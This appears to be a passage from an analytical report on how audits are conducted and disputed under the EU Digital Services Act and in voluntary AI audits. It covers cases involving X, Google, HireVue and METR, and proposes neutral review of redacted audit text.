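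In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million over that archive, researchers' access to public data and the blue checkmarks that users can buy. BDO had declined to conclude on all three. *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) reports that the Commission calculated X's staff spent an average of only 53 to 79 seconds reviewing each application for verified status. The fine shows that the duties were specific enough to judge, though it doesn't prove what BDO would have found, because the investigation began before the period BDO audited. The Commission has not yet ruled on the systemic risk duties that led FTI to its negative conclusions.

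### Google's objection

Google disputed the grading rule. EY audited five Google services in 2025, including Search and YouTube, and gave each a negative overall opinion. According to Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025), the audits covered 352 obligations across the five services, and EY found Google had met 331 of them, or 94%. Google objects that a single negative conclusion makes the whole opinion negative, even if it concerns paperwork, an isolated event or a problem already fixed. Google says it had fixed 18 of the 21 problems by the time it replied.

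The rule that one negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative is crude, as Google says. EY gave YouTube a negative conclusion because 24 of its 33 sets of terms weren't available in every official EU language. But Google's 94% figure is also crude, because it gives every obligation equal weight. YouTube failed to deal promptly with 3 of the 10 reports that EY tested from "trusted flaggers", organisations whose reports of illegal content must take priority. EY's limit for errors is 5%, yet this 30% error rate counts as only one of the 352 obligations in Google's total.

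The wording also makes the results hard to interpret. EY often wrote that a service had complied "in all material respects, except that" it had done something wrong. In a financial audit, that phrase would usually signal a qualified opinion, but under the DSA the conclusion is negative. Meta (2024) described five such results for Facebook and Instagram as "except for" findings, which sounds much milder than a negative conclusion. The reports are public, so readers can compare these descriptions with the auditors' conclusions.

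### The 2026 reports

In the audit reports that platforms published in late 2026, auditors again declined to judge compliance with duties under investigation. KPMG said it couldn't assess TikTok's measures on protecting minors, transparency and tools for reporting illegal content, because regulators in Brussels or Dublin were examining them. Deloitte excluded seven areas from its audit of Shein, an online shop, saying that information about the Commission's proceedings was confidential and that it couldn't get all of it.

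FTI continued to disagree with its clients. Pornhub refused to check the age of all its visitors, arguing that this would push people towards less safe sites and put adults' privacy at risk. Scott and Jahangir report that FTI rejected this reasoning and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. FTI also took over the audit of AliExpress from KPMG, which had done the first round. AliExpress rated the risk of fraud on its platform "very low", but FTI found that it hadn't shown that its measures against illegal, unsafe and suspected counterfeit products were effective enough. In July, the European Commission had fined the company for failing to assess and reduce the risks from such products (European Commission, *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

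These refusals also make trends hard to interpret. KPMG (2026) calculates that negative conclusions fell from 11% to 6% between the first and second rounds, while positive ones rose from 72% to 79%. Some of this change reflects real improvement, such as Google's fixes. But X's negative conclusions on systemic risk disappeared because its new auditor reached no conclusion on those duties.

### HireVue's description of a narrow audit

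Even when the parties agree on the scope, the auditee may later describe the result as if the audit had covered more. In January 2021 HireVue, which sells video interviews and automated assessments to employers, announced that it had stopped using facial analysis to assess job applicants. It also said that an audit by ORCAA, the consultancy founded by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, had found that HireVue's assessments worked as advertised on fairness and bias.

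Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, who had read the audit, disputed this in the magazine Fast Company. He wrote that ORCAA had examined only assessments for early-career candidates, and not facial analysis or predictions of employees' performance, which had attracted much of the criticism. The audit's narrow scope was acceptable in itself, but employers and applicants who read the announcement could easily think that ORCAA had cleared all of HireVue's products.

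An auditor can reduce this risk through engagement terms that require the auditee to publish the scope statement beside any quotation from the report and let the auditor publicly correct misleading summaries. BDO's report on X bars anyone from reproducing or referring to it without written permission, apart from the publication that the DSA requires. This protects BDO, but it would also discourage critics like Engler from quoting the report. A clause that binds only the auditee would serve readers better.

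### Disputes that nobody can settle

Under the DSA, the Commission can overrule both the platform and its auditor, but it has not settled every dispute between them. Albert reported in December 2025 that the Commission had yet to formally address whether auditors may decline to judge compliance with duties under investigation. On 4 December 2026 it opened a call for evidence for its evaluation of the Act, which it aims to finish by November 2027. The topics listed in The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026) don't include audits, though auditors and researchers could raise the issue.

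In voluntary audits of AI companies, the parties often have nobody to appeal to.

| Dispute | Who can decide now | What nobody can decide |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as the system | For an ISO 42001 certificate, the certification body; for AIUC-1, AIUC | Whether a voluntary assessment should have covered the whole company |
| Which versions and uses the audit covers | The parties, or a court if they have a contract | Whether an unmentioned change makes an old conclusion invalid |
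| What the auditor may see | A court can enforce the access a developer promised | Whether the developer should have promised more |
| What the auditor may publish | A court can enforce the contract's redaction rules | Whether the public's need to know outweighs a trade secret |
| How the auditee describes the result | Consumer-protection agencies, if the description is deceptive | Whether an accurate but selective quotation gives a fair picture |

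The EU's AI Office comes closest to being able to settle disputes over access, because it supervises the providers of general-purpose models. It could assess whether a developer that signed the code of practice had given its evaluators "appropriate" access, although the code doesn't define the term. The American companies' White House accord has no equivalent body to do this. An employment court might one day decide whether OpenAI dismissed its researchers fairly, but not how much access METR should have had.

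Disputes over redactions could be the easiest of these to resolve. METR can publicly question a redaction at Anthropic, but readers can't judge who is right without seeing the redacted text. A neutral reviewer, bound by the same secrecy rules as METR, could read the text and publish only a decision on whether Anthropic needed to remove it. Anthropic and METR could appoint the reviewer by contract. The reviewer would have power only over companies that agreed to it, unless a government created something like the oversight body that Brundage and colleagues propose.
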